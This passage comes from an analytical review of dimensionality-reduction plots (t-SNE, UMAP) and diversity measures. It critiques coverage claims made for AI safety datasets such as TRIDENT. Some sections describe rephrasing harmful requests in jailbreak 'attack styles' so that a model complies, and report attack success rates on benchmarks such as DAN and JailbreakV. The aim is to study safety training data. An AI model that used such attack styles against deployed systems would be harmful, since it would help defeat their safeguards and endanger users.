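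A third theorem shows that adding one point can make a clustered dataset and an unclustered one look the same. For any even number of points from four up, there is a dataset with a silhouette of 0 however it is divided, and another with a silhouette of at least 0.42 for some division. Adding the same point to both gives them identical stationary layouts. The proof requires an impractical perplexity of 1, but experiments at ordinary settings had similar results. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the centre. In so many dimensions, the centre is the nearest neighbour of most points, and the two islands in the plot disappeared.

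The last theorem limits how far t-SNE can set an outlier apart. The limit applies to the gap between one dot and all the others, divided by the width of the others (or by 1, if they are narrower than that). However extreme the outlier is in the data, this ratio can't exceed about 3.27 in any stationary layout of more than two points, apart from a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. This is because every point's probabilities add up to 1, so even the most remote example has neighbours that attract it. In practice the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2.

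Bergam and colleagues also demonstrated these failures on real data:

- For 2,638 blood cells, they built an "impostor" dataset with almost no separation between clusters. Its t-SNE plot was nearly indistinguishable from the original's.
- In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in.
- For embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 points designed to disrupt the plot halved its silhouette. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not weaken the clusters at all.

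The first theorem proves that any plot with strong clusters could have come from a dataset with weak ones, but not that this happens often. The weakly clustered dataset also keeps the order of the original distances, so each example has the same nearest neighbours in both datasets. A reader can't infer from the plot how different the groups are, which is the component of diversity that ecologists call disparity. The result on outliers is also a problem for diversity claims, because an alignment dataset's most unusual examples may look like ordinary members of a cluster.

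The proofs apply only to t-SNE. In experiments with UMAP, the impostor dataset again produced a similar plot, though the islands moved, and nearly equidistant data again gave unstable layouts. Adding a single point distorted the plot less than it did with t-SNE. Many people reduce embeddings with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact cancellation. Even with this step, Bergam and colleagues found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

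### Splits, gaps and settings

t-SNE and UMAP can also break up data that has no breaks. Chari and Pachter, whose wider critique comes below, ran UMAP on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. At some settings the continuous sheet became separate islands. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedOR*, who propose a rival method, list false splits of this sort as one of two common failures, the other being that t-SNE and UMAP miss clusters that do exist. A dataset of messages that range gradually from rudeness to death threats might therefore look like several distinct kinds of harassment.

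A t-SNE or UMAP plot may place examples that belong between two groups inside one of them. De Bodt and colleagues give the example of human genomes, where a child whose parents come from different continents can appear within one parent's cluster. A prompt that combines fraud with harassment could likewise appear in either cluster, which would make the two harms look more separate than they are.

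The gaps between islands are no more reliable. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, simulated ten equidistant clusters. t-SNE drew some of them in a ring around the others, so some pairs looked closer than others. They add that if the dots start from random positions, the relative positions of the islands mean nothing. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, recommend starting from a PCA layout, which gives a more faithful overall arrangement, although no starting point can make ten clusters equidistant on a page.

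The number of islands also depends on the settings. The 2019 tutorial *Current best practices in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* warns that it can vary strongly with the perplexity. Chari and Pachter compared mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb, using 5 and then 50 neighbours. Some groups of cells seemed to exist in only one of the two conditions at one setting, but in both at the other. It is not unusual to try ten settings and publish the plot with the most islands, but the number of islands is then partly the researcher's choice.

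### The dispute over single-cell biology

Biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells use these plots more than almost anyone, and have argued about them most. To measure what the plots lose, Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest in the plot. The Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, averaged more than 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, the sets share about 14 of their 30 neighbours.

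Larger-scale relationships were distorted too. Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings in the plots correlated at most 0.4 with those in the data. Within small groups of cells, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew by a factor of 4 to 200. Some distortion is unavoidable, because preserving all the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

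People often use these plots to judge how well two datasets mix, by laying one over the other. Chari and Pachter merged two collections of pancreas cells by two methods, which mixed the collections to a similar degree in the original space. In the UMAP plots, however, the cells looked well mixed after one method and unmixed after the other. A developer who overlays a safety dataset on a sample of real conversations, to show that it covers similar content, could therefore see more overlap than there is, or less.

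To show how little the shapes mean, Chari and Pachter also wrote a program, Picasso, that arranges the cells in the outline of an elephant. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They conclude that such plots are counterproductive even for exploring data, because a user can't tell which patterns are real without already knowing the answer.

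Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. Biologists mostly want to see whether cell types separate, so Lause and colleagues checked whether a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot could predict its type. More than 90% of the predictions were right for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% for the elephant and for PCA. They also measured neighbour recall, the share of a cell's ten true nearest neighbours that are still among its ten nearest in the plot. It was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for the other two, though no method reached 40%. So t-SNE and UMAP usually replace a cell's exact neighbours with other cells of the same type.

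The cell types in these datasets came from clustering the same measurements, which could favour methods that draw clusters. However, Lause and colleagues got the same result on a simulated dataset whose true types they knew, so the claim that t-SNE and UMAP are as arbitrary as an elephant-shaped plot is wrong. They did not address the rest of the critique, including the misleading pictures of mixed datasets.

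Both sides agree that t-SNE and UMAP plots distort distances, which is the point that matters most for diversity. Lause and colleagues advise against calculating anything from the plots, but defend them because they show which cells belong together. A similar plot of prompts might well show that a dataset contains several groups. To judge how varied the dataset is, a reader also needs to know how different the groups are and how much the examples within each one vary. Both depend on distances, which the elephant plot preserved about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

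### Checks that can accompany a plot

Neighbour recall is the easiest check to report, and de Bodt and colleagues recommend it for any plot that a paper's argument relies on heavily. The score needs to be compared with chance. For 10,000 prompts and ten neighbours, a random layout scores about 0.1%, so a recall of 20% is far better than chance even though four in five of the true neighbours are missing.

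If the examples have labels, you can check the neighbour probabilities before drawing the plot. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) defines two scores for this. Precision is the share of an example's neighbour weight that goes to examples with the same label, and recall is the share of the other examples with that label that are among its neighbours. If a fraud prompt in the dataset with 910 prompts about fraud has 30 equally weighted neighbours and 24 are about fraud, its precision is 80% and its recall is 24/909, or 2.6%. Increasing the perplexity usually raises recall and lowers precision. If precision is low at every setting, the labels don't match any grouping in the embeddings, and tuning won't produce a trustworthy plot that separates them. If both scores are high and the islands still don't appear, the problem is how the method placed the dots.

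Running the method several times, with different random seeds and a range of perplexities, shows which features of the plot are accidents of a single run. This takes little compute, and some researchers do it routinely. *Sex- and age-specific development of ssRNA virus receptor expression*, a study of the human brain, ran den-SNE with several seeds to confirm that its layout was stable. But a stable plot can still be inaccurate. t-SNE would spread out the 5,000 paraphrases in every run, because each run applies the same perplexity rule.

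Distances in the picture need a separate check against the original embeddings. A Shepard diagram plots each pair's distance in the picture against its distance in the data, and a rank correlation measures how well the two sets of distances agree in order. Many papers instead report "normalized stress", which adds up the squared differences between the two sets of distances. *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized* (Smelser, Miller and Kobourov, 2024) showed that this score changes when the picture is enlarged or shrunk. On a dataset of iris flowers, a random layout scored better than t-SNE once all the pictures were enlarged enough. Rank correlation avoids this problem, as does a version of stress that first finds the best scale for each picture.

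Other tools mark the distortions on the plot itself. Saidi and colleagues' distance measure can show where an existing plot has torn a connected region apart. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a software package, distortions, that highlights neighbourhoods a plot has split artificially. The island of paraphrases would be smaller in a densMAP or den-SNE plot than in the ordinary one, so comparing the two plots would reveal it.

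For a claim about diversity, though, it is simpler to measure each group directly than to use a plot. A developer can group the prompts in the original embedding space, then report the number of prompts and the average similarity for each group. In the example of the two islands, the averages of 0.8 and 0 would show a difference that isn't visible in the plot. De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering two-dimensional projections such as these plots, because the clusters will include the projection's errors.

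### What a plot is good for

A plot is most useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. According to de Bodt and colleagues, people have used such plots to find groups of retracted papers among scientific abstracts, as well as wrong labels and duplicated samples in other data. The developer of an alignment dataset could colour the dots by source, by type of harm or by whether the response is a refusal, and then read a few dozen examples from any cluster that looks odd. A cluster that comes from a single source may be one template with different names filled in. If refusals and helpful answers never appear in the same cluster, the model might be able to learn which topics to refuse without learning why. These interpretations are guesses until someone checks them against the text and the original embeddings.

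A plot is of little use for finding what a dataset lacks. t-SNE and UMAP place only the examples they are given, and the white space between clusters comes from the repulsion between dots, so a missing type of harm doesn't appear as a gap. Placing a new dataset on a map made from an older one doesn't solve the problem. When Chari and Pachter used UMAP to place uniformly scattered points on a map made from single-cell data, the points took on a false structure much like that of the cells. Prompts unlike anything in the older dataset could therefore appear to belong to its topics.

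## Do published coverage claims for safety datasets hold up?

Two studies from 2025 use plots of this kind to support claims about coverage, and both also give numbers. *TRIDENT* presents its safety data as broader than six older datasets. The other study pools five safety benchmarks and concludes that their prompts fall into six distinct kinds of harm.

### TRIDENT's data and its plot

*TRIDENT* started from the 14 domains of harm, such as defamation and privacy, that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 uses. For each domain, a small Llama model without safety training wrote scenarios, invented people who might appear in them, and wrote harmful requests in those people's voices. The model also invented acquaintances for these people, to try to reach harms outside the 14 domains. Llama Guard discarded requests it classified as safe, another filter removed requests worded too much like earlier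 ones, and GPT-4o-mini wrote safe replies.

The result, TRIDENT-Core, has 26,311 examples. A second dataset, TRIDENT-Edge, has 18,773 and adds six families of attack styles, which are ways of phrasing a harmful request so that a model is more likely to comply. A rephrased request replaced the original only if it got past Llama 3.1 8B, the model the researchers later trained.

On a t-SNE plot of embeddings, TRIDENT-Core covers a larger area than the six older datasets combined, and the researchers take this as confirmation of its lexical diversity. But t-SNE tends to spread a group over more area when it has more examples, and the paper doesn't report the number of dots for each dataset. If the plot included all of TRIDENT-Core and 3,000 examples from each of the others, TRIDENT-Core would have 59% of the dots and could easily cover more than half of the occupied area without being any more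 varied. If all seven datasets have the same number of dots, the larger area would be stronger evidence of diversity, though still not a measurement of it.

The plot offers some evidence that TRIDENT-Core isn't a copy of the older datasets, since many of its dots lie where the others have none. But this difference could be stylistic, because a single model wrote all of TRIDENT-Core's requests in the voices of invented characters. A second plot partly addresses this problem by using short descriptions of each request's intent, which GPT-4o-mini extracted. On that plot, TRIDENT-Core overlaps with the older datasets and also extends beyond them. A more direct test would measure the distance from each TRIDENT-Core request to the nearest older request in the original embedding space.

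TRIDENT-Core's lead is smaller in the word statistics that accompany the plot. It has the highest word entropy, at 10.21 compared with 10.01 for the dataset WildBreak. If these figures are in bits, as their size suggests, TRIDENT-Core has about 15% more effective words than WildBreak. An older dataset scores higher than TRIDENT-Core on two of the other word measures.

### Effective categories

The best evidence for TRIDENT-Core's breadth comes from counting requests in each of 100 harm categories. GPT-4o drew up the categories, GPT-4o-mini sorted the requests into them, and the paper reports the entropy and variance of the counts for each dataset.

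To convert the entropies into effective numbers of categories, we need the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't give. With 100 categories, entropy can't exceed ln 100 = 4.61 in natural logarithms or log₂ 100 = 6.64 in base 2. All seven reported values are above 5, so they must be in base 2, and the effective number is 2 raised to the entropy.

| Dataset | Entropy (bits) | Effective categories, *q* = 1 | Effective categories, *q* = 2 (if 3,000 requests) |
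|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Core | 6.21 | 74 | 62 |
| WildChat | 5.56 | 47 | 42 |
| HH-RLHF | 5.51 | 46 | 37 |
| WildBreak | 5.49 | 45 | 30 |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.25 | 38 | 30 |
| AART | 5.19 | 37 | 27 |
| AttaQ | 5.08 | 34 | 29 |

TRIDENT-Core's entropy is only 12% higher than WildChat's, but it has 57% more effective categories. The TRIDENT paper therefore understates its own result by reporting raw entropy.

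The last column comes from the variances. If *V* is the variance of the number of requests per category, *K* the number of categories and *N* the number of requests, then

Σ *p*² = 1/*K* + *KV*/*N*²

and the Hill number of order 2 is one divided by this sum. The paper doesn't give *N* for this comparison, but the formula limits it. TRIDENT-Core's variance is 557, and its order-2 number can't exceed its order-1 number of 74, so *N* can't be more than about 4,000. The same argument gives limits between about 3,300 and 4,200 for the other datasets. All seven are consistent with samples of 3,000, the size the researchers used for training, so TRIDENT-Core's lead probably doesn't come from having a larger sample.

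These figures are better evidence than the plot because they have a definite meaning and other people can check them. But they depend on the labels, and the 100 categories subdivide the same 14 Llama Guard domains that guided the writing of TRIDENT-Core. This gives TRIDENT-Core an advantage over datasets built on other plans. The published list of categories has 116 names rather than 100, but this doesn't affect the conversion to effective numbers.

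The researchers addressed the first problem by re-sorting all seven datasets under two taxonomies from other papers. They published the resulting percentages, which convert to the following effective numbers at *q* = 1.

| Dataset | Seven-category taxonomy | Eight-category taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Core | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| WildBreak | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| WildChat | 4.0 | 3.7 |
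| Safe-RLHF | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AttaQ | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| AART | 1.9 | 2.2 |

TRIDENT-Core ranks first under all three taxonomies, which is good support for the claim that it spreads its requests more evenly across types of harm. The other ranks are less stable. WildChat ranks second under the longest taxonomy but fourth and fifth under the two new ones, because more than half of its harmful requests fall into one broad category in each. The longest taxonomy has ten categories for sexual content alone.

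Errors by the labelling model could still inflate the numbers. Suppose a dataset contains only fraud, and the model assigns 20% of the requests each to a random one of 100 categories. The dataset would appear to have 4.1 effective categories instead of one. Such errors would distort comparisons if the model made more of them on some datasets than on others. The paper reports no human check of the category labels. Three people rated a sample of 50 instructions, and the researchers cite the results as a sign of diversity, but the criteria were how malicious each request was and the quality of the reply and the language.

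### Training on 3,000 examples from each dataset

To see whether diversity makes a model safer, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples from each dataset, TRIDENT-Edge and the six older ones. GPT-4o-mini graded the trained models' responses to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The attack success rate is the share of responses that received a 5.

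| Test set | Connection to the training data | Before training | After TRIDENT-Edge | After the best older dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, rephrased | Uses an attack style from TRIDENT-Edge | 41% | 3% | 6% (Safe-RLHF) |
| AdvBench, rephrased | Uses an attack style from TRIDENT-Edge | 44% | 9% | 14% (WildBreak) |
| EdgeBench | Consists of requests from TRIDENT-Edge | 85% | 18% | 21% (WildBreak) |
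| BaseBench | Consists of requests from four older datasets | 18% | 2% | 2% (AART) |
| HarmBench | None reported | 19% | 2% | 1% (AttaQ) |
| StrongReject | None reported | 25% | 9% | 7% (AttaQ, WildBreak) |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | None reported | 35% | 8% | 6% (WildBreak) |

TRIDENT-Edge has the lowest average, at 7.3%, followed by WildBreak at 10.4%. However, TRIDENT-Edge beats every other dataset only on the three test sets that share its attack styles or requests. On each of the three sets with no reported connection to it, at least one older dataset does slightly better. TRIDENT-Edge still has the lowest average over those three, 6.3% compared with 7.3% for WildBreak, but a difference this small could be due to chance, and the paper gives no error bars.

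The datasets also differ in their replies. AART, AttaQ, WildBreak and WildChat contain only requests, so the researchers generated safe replies for them with the same GPT-4o-mini procedure they used for TRIDENT. HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF came with their own replies. The four datasets with new replies average between 10% and 17% attack success, while Safe-RLHF averages 19% and HH-RLHF 32%. The number of effective categories doesn't explain this pattern, because HH-RLHF has 46 and AART has 37, yet HH-RLHF's attack success rate is more than twice as high. Better replies plausibly explain much of the gap, but two datasets with their own replies are too few to settle it.

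The selection of requests could also matter, because a rephrased request entered TRIDENT-Edge only if it got past Llama 3.1 8B. The dataset therefore concentrates on that model's weaknesses, and uniformly difficult requests might improve the model more than varied but easier ones. To test whether the results carry over to other models, the researchers trained Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on TRIDENT-Edge and on WildBreak. TRIDENT-Edge gave a lower attack success rate in five of six comparisons. On StrongReject, Gemma's rate was 18% with TRIDENT-Edge and 49% with WildBreak. The benefit therefore isn't limited to the model that helped select the data, though requests that defeat one model may well be hard for others too.

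Three people also graded responses from the Llama models, and their grades again favoured TRIDENT-Edge over WildBreak, by 7.9% to 10.0% on average. But on EdgeBench, they put the untrained model's attack success rate at 41%, far below the 85% from GPT-4o-mini's grading.

The experiment shows that TRIDENT-Edge is a good training set, but not that diversity caused the improvement, because the datasets also differ in difficulty, replies and resemblance to the tests. The category figures are for TRIDENT-Core, not the dataset used for training.

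### The three ablations

An ablation removes one feature to see how much it contributed. *TRIDENT* includes an ablation for each kind of diversity it aims for. These ablations are stronger evidence than the comparison between datasets because they hold more of the other features constant.

The ablation on wording compared training on three sets of 3,000 examples: a random sample of TRIDENT-Core, a version reworded by a model in simpler vocabulary, and a selection of requests with very similar wording. Average attack success over seven test sets was 27% before training, 12% after training on the random sample, and 19% after training on either of the other two. The random sample did best on every test set.

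This result is consistent, but more than the wording changed. Requests with similar wording are often about similar topics, so the third set probably covered fewer harms as well. The rewritten version is a cleaner comparison because it was supposed to preserve each request's intent, but simpler requests may be less detailed or less like the test prompts.

The ablation on intent compared a model trained only on violent and non-violent crimes with one trained on all 14 domains. The requests in both training sets were similar in length, and the test requests came from TRIDENT-Core. The researchers published the results as a chart without numerical values. The narrowly trained model did somewhat better on the two crime domains and worse on the other 12.

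This pattern would appear if each model did best on the topics it was trained on. The broader training set included examples from every domain in the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety helps with a kind of harm missing from the training data. The researchers could have checked this by leaving one domain out of both training sets and testing the models on it.

The ablation on attack styles compared the same requests phrased in one style, in a second style, and in the mixture from TRIDENT-Edge.

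| Test set | Before training | First style only | Second style only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, rephrased in the first style | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, rephrased in a third style | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| StrongReject | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| SC-Safety | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |
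| Average | 37% | 24% | 20% | 10% |

In the AdvBench row, training on the first style left the model slightly more vulnerable to the third, which shows how badly narrow training can transfer. The mixture's good result there is less surprising because it included the third style. Its advantage on DAN and JailbreakV, two collections of other researchers' attacks, is smaller but more relevant to unfamiliar attacks.

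The XSTest row is harder to explain by familiarity alone. The mixture contained fewer examples of the first style than the dataset devoted to it, yet it protected the model better against that style. Variety may have helped the model learn to recognize harmful intent under different phrasings. But the mixture also had an advantage because it included only requests that had got past the model before training. The paper doesn't mention the same filter for the single-style datasets. Applying the filter to all three datasets would separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty.

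### Six clusters in five benchmarks

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, pooled harmful prompts from Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and a dataset from the company Gretel. They wanted to find harms that some benchmarks cover and others neglect, without relying on each benchmark's own categories. They embedded the prompts, reduced the embeddings' dimensions with UMAP or t-SNE, and grouped the results with k-means.

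K-means divides data into *k* clusters, where the user chooses *k*. It starts with *k* provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This lowers the total squared distance between the points and their centres. K-means always produces *k* clusters, even if the data has no natural groups.

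Bennion and colleagues judged the clusters by their silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and it is negative for a point that lies closer to another cluster than to its own. The chosen configuration scored 0.470, roughly what one would get if the nearest other cluster were 1.9 times as far away as a point's own cluster. They describe this as clear separation that suggests "strong thematic boundaries".

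That description is too generous by the usual rules of thumb. The tutorial site Baeldung cites a 1990 scale on which scores above 0.70 indicate strong structure, 0.51 to 0.70 reasonable structure, and lower scores poor structure. In a similar table from the learning platform Hyperskill, structure with a score between 0.26 and 0.5 "might be artificial". These bands are only rough guides. *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering* (2025) shows how to calculate a ceiling on the score for a particular dataset, which is a fairer standard than a perfect 1.

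### Which distances the score used

A silhouette score of 0.47 means something quite different if the distances are measured in the original embedding space rather than on a UMAP plot. Bennion and colleagues never state outright which distances they used, but they probably used those on the plot. They write that they use two dimensions for clustering, and their distance formula has only two coordinates. In a talk on the paper, Bennion said that reducing the dimensions gave manageable values to cluster on.

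If the silhouette score was calculated on a UMAP plot, it measures how well UMAP separated the dots, and UMAP can exaggerate gaps or create them. Van der Hoorn and colleagues show two UMAP plots with the same settings that produced different silhouettes for one class of data, because points from another class landed among its dots in only one of the plots. They conclude that a silhouette calculated on a plot reflects the quality of the projection, not whether it matches the data. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can produce strong clusters from weakly clustered data, which is a more general reason for the same caution.

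Even on a flat plane, 0.47 is not far above the silhouette score k-means can produce on data with no clusters. If dots are spread evenly over a square and k-means divides it into quarters, the score is about 0.4. Dots spread evenly along a line and divided in half score 0.63. The benchmark prompts may well be more clustered than this, but to show it, the researchers would need to compare their score with one from unclustered data processed the same way.

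Their selection procedure also favoured high scores. They tried 16 combinations of embedding model, distance measure, projection method and settings, looking for the best silhouette score. Among those with statistically similar scores, they chose the fastest, which ranked second according to Bennion. This is a sensible way to get a clear picture, but it means the chosen combination's score isn't independent evidence that the clusters are real.

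The choice of six clusters is also questionable. The silhouette score peaked at 0.455 with six clusters, while another method suggested five. Bennion called the low number counterintuitive because the benchmarks' own lists of harms are longer. Six groups may just be the division that looks neatest on the plot. GPT-4 named the harm in each cluster after seeing four of its prompts, so the names may fit the remaining prompts poorly.

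UMAP sometimes improves clustering. *Unveiling 3D Ocean Biogeochemical Provinces in the North Atlantic* (2025) found that every clustering method it tried worked better on UMAP output than on the original ocean measurements. But that data had only six dimensions, and the study reduced them to three, which loses far less information than reducing hundreds of dimensions to two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) found that UMAP made clusters harder to interpret when applied to the internal activity of a neural network for radio reception. Clustering with UMAP produced 1,176 compact clusters with no clear physical meaning, while clustering without it produced 139 that were easier to interpret.

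Bennion and colleagues also treat the positions of the clusters as meaningful, citing the closeness of criminal planning and controlled substances as support for their method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often ignore advice against interpreting distances between clusters on dimensionality reduction plots. *ClusterGraph* (2024) shows how these distances can mislead. It applied k-means to a UMAP plot of protein data from mice, then measured the distances between the ten clusters in the original space. The cluster that looked like an outlier on the plot wasn't one, and a cluster near the centre of the plot was far from the others.

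### Separation is not diversity

Even a high silhouette in the original space wouldn't show that the benchmarks are diverse. A collection with 1,000 exact copies of each of six prompts would score a perfect 1, because every point's distance to the rest of its cluster would be zero. Replacing the copies with varied prompts on the same six topics would make the collection more diverse but lower its silhouette, because the score measures how tight and separate the clusters are.

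The more useful part of the study is its comparison of how each benchmark's prompts are spread over the clusters. Bennion and colleagues report that Gretel's prompts concentrate on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. But these two benchmarks also have much longer prompts, with median lengths above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. Embeddings can reflect length and style as well as topic, so some clusters might separate long, detailed scenarios from short questions. The researchers acknowledge that prompt length may be a confounder, though they also suggest that it reflects different approaches to testing.

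To check whether prompt length explains why WildGuardMix stands out for self-harm, researchers could compare only prompts of similar length, or cluster one-sentence descriptions of what each prompt asks for, much as *TRIDENT* extracted intents. If WildGuardMix still stood out, prompt length would be an unlikely explanation. Sorting all the prompts into one shared list of harms would test the same finding without a projection.

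## Which diversity measures track performance after instruction tuning?

*TRIDENT*'s comparison between datasets couldn't isolate the effect of diversity. A cleaner test is to draw many datasets of equal size from one pool, train a model on each, and check which diversity measures predict the models' performance. Two studies from 2025 did this for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses to make a model generally helpful.

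The larger comparison, *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025), tests eleven existing measures and a new one it proposes, NovelSum. The eleven include versions of all the common measures that Wu lists: the Vendi score, cluster counts, pairwise distances and lexical diversity.

### The NovelSum study

The pool held about 396,000 examples from three public collections, WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat. Yang and colleagues built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples, most of them with these methods:

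| Method | How it picks examples |
|---|---|
| Random | Draws them at random from the pool |
| K-means | Divides the pool into clusters and takes equally many from each |
| K-Center-Greedy | Keeps adding the example farthest from everything chosen so far |
| Repr Filter | Adds random examples but skips any too similar to one already chosen |
| QDIT | Keeps adding the example that most improves how well the selection represents the pool |
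| Farthest | Takes the examples with the largest total distance to all others |
| Duplicate | Takes between 1 and 5,000 examples and copies them until there are 10,000 |

They also drew random samples from single collections, including two outside the pool, Alpaca and Dolly.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and used GPT-4 to score the resulting models on MT-bench, which tests multi-turn conversations, and AlpacaEval, which tests single answers. They converted each result to a z-score (the number of standard deviations above or below the average) and added the two. They then calculated how strongly each diversity measure correlated with this total, averaging Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which compares only rankings. They repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B and 25 datasets.

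### What the measures calculate

Facility location measures how well a dataset represents the pool. For every example *j* in the pool, it finds the most similar example *i* in the dataset, and it adds up these similarities:

FL = Σ_j max_i sim(*i*, *j*)

Yang and colleagues print the formula with the smallest distance in place of the largest similarity, which would make lower scores better. But their appendix describes similarities, and the results fit the similarity version. A random selection scores 299,000, which works out to an average similarity of 0.76 over the 396,000 examples.

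Cluster entropy measures how evenly a dataset is spread over the pool. Yang and colleagues divided the pool into 1,000 clusters with k-means and computed the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the dataset in each cluster. The scores, which must be in bits, are equivalent to an even spread over 891 clusters for a random selection and 630 for K-Center-Greedy.

Nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from each example to the closest other example in the dataset:

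NN = (1/*n*) Σ_i min_j≠i *d*_ij

NovelSum also starts from distances between examples, but adjusts them in two ways:

NovelSum = Σ_i Σ_j≠i (1/*r*_ij)^α × σ_j^β × *d*_ij

Here *r*_ij is the rank of *j* among the neighbours of *i*, with the nearest ranked 1. With α = 1, the setting in the main experiments, the three nearest neighbours have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Suppose a prompt has three neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Ignoring σ, its novelty is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the nearest neighbour becomes an exact copy, novelty falls by 25%, to 0.6, while the plain sum of distances falls by 12%, from 1.7 to 1.5.

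The factor σ_j is one divided by the total distance from *j* to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool, so it is large where the pool is dense. With β = 0.5, distances to an example count twice as much if its neighbours in the pool are four times as close. Yang and colleagues justify this weighting by reasoning that prompts about mathematics or code lie close together, but a model can still learn different things from them. This could backfire with alignment data, because a pool with thousands of prompts from one fraud template is dense due to repetition, yet NovelSum would magnify the small differences between those prompts.

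### The correlations

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D (type-token ratio adjusted for length) | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Log determinant of the similarity table | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Pairwise cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score (order 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.60 |
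| Pairwise Euclidean distance | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Cluster inertia (squared distances to cluster centres) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius (spread along each embedding dimension) | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The two word measures did worst, but Yang and colleagues calculated them within each example and averaged the results, so repetition across examples doesn't affect the scores. The datasets made of one example copied 10,000 times have the highest type-token ratio in the LLaMA experiment, 0.887. This is a good reason not to use the per-example version, but it is weak evidence about word statistics calculated over a whole collection.

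The published Vendi scores reach 25 million, although the score for 10,000 examples can't exceed 10,000. The calculation seems to have left out dividing the similarity matrix by the number of examples. Dividing the LLaMA scores by 10,000 gives sensible values: 1.08 for copies of one example, 7.2 for copies of ten, 50 for copies of 100, and 1,610 for a random selection. Because all the datasets are the same size, the missing step would not affect the correlations.

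### Why each measure favours its own selections

Several selection methods maximize, or nearly maximize, one of the measures. K-Center-Greedy keeps examples far apart, so its datasets have the highest nearest-neighbour distance, 0.86 compared with 0.61 for random selection. K-means takes the same number of examples from each cluster, so it has the highest cluster entropy. QDIT maximizes facility location directly. These methods guarantee a high score on the measure that guided the selection, so that score isn't evidence that the dataset is better for training.

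Each measure also leaves out some diversity that the others capture. For example, the Farthest datasets have 92 effective clusters, and 100 examples copied 100 times each have 91. Models trained on the Farthest datasets did well, while those trained on the copies did badly. Cluster entropy doesn't distinguish the two because it doesn't measure how different the examples within a cluster are.

Distance-based measures have the opposite problem. They give K-means and QDIT low scores because these methods select many examples from dense parts of the pool, yet models trained on those examples performed well. Repr Filter's selections have the second-highest nearest-neighbour distance among the existing methods, but LLaMA performed worse when trained on them than on randomly selected data.

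Distance measures handle duplicates poorly. Average pairwise cosine distance is 0.634 both for a random selection and for 100 examples copied 100 times, because only about 1% of the pairs in the second dataset are copies of each other. Nearest-neighbour distance is too sensitive to duplicates. It is practically zero once every example has one copy, so 5,000 examples that each appear twice score no better than 50 that each appear 200 times.

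### How far to trust the 0.97

Nearly half of the LLaMA datasets (24) consist of duplicates. (The published list adds up to 53 only if it includes three datasets that Yang and colleagues say they left out of the correlations.) Extreme cases like these widen the range of both diversity and performance, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The model trained on 100 repeated examples had a total z-score of −1.35, while the five main methods for choosing distinct examples from the pool scored between 1.05 and 1.32.

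A developer is more likely to choose among those five methods: K-means, K-Center-Greedy, QDIT, Repr Filter and random selection. Correlating their published average scores with performance gives a very different result.

| Measure | LLaMA, all datasets | LLaMA, five methods | Qwen, all datasets | Qwen, five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
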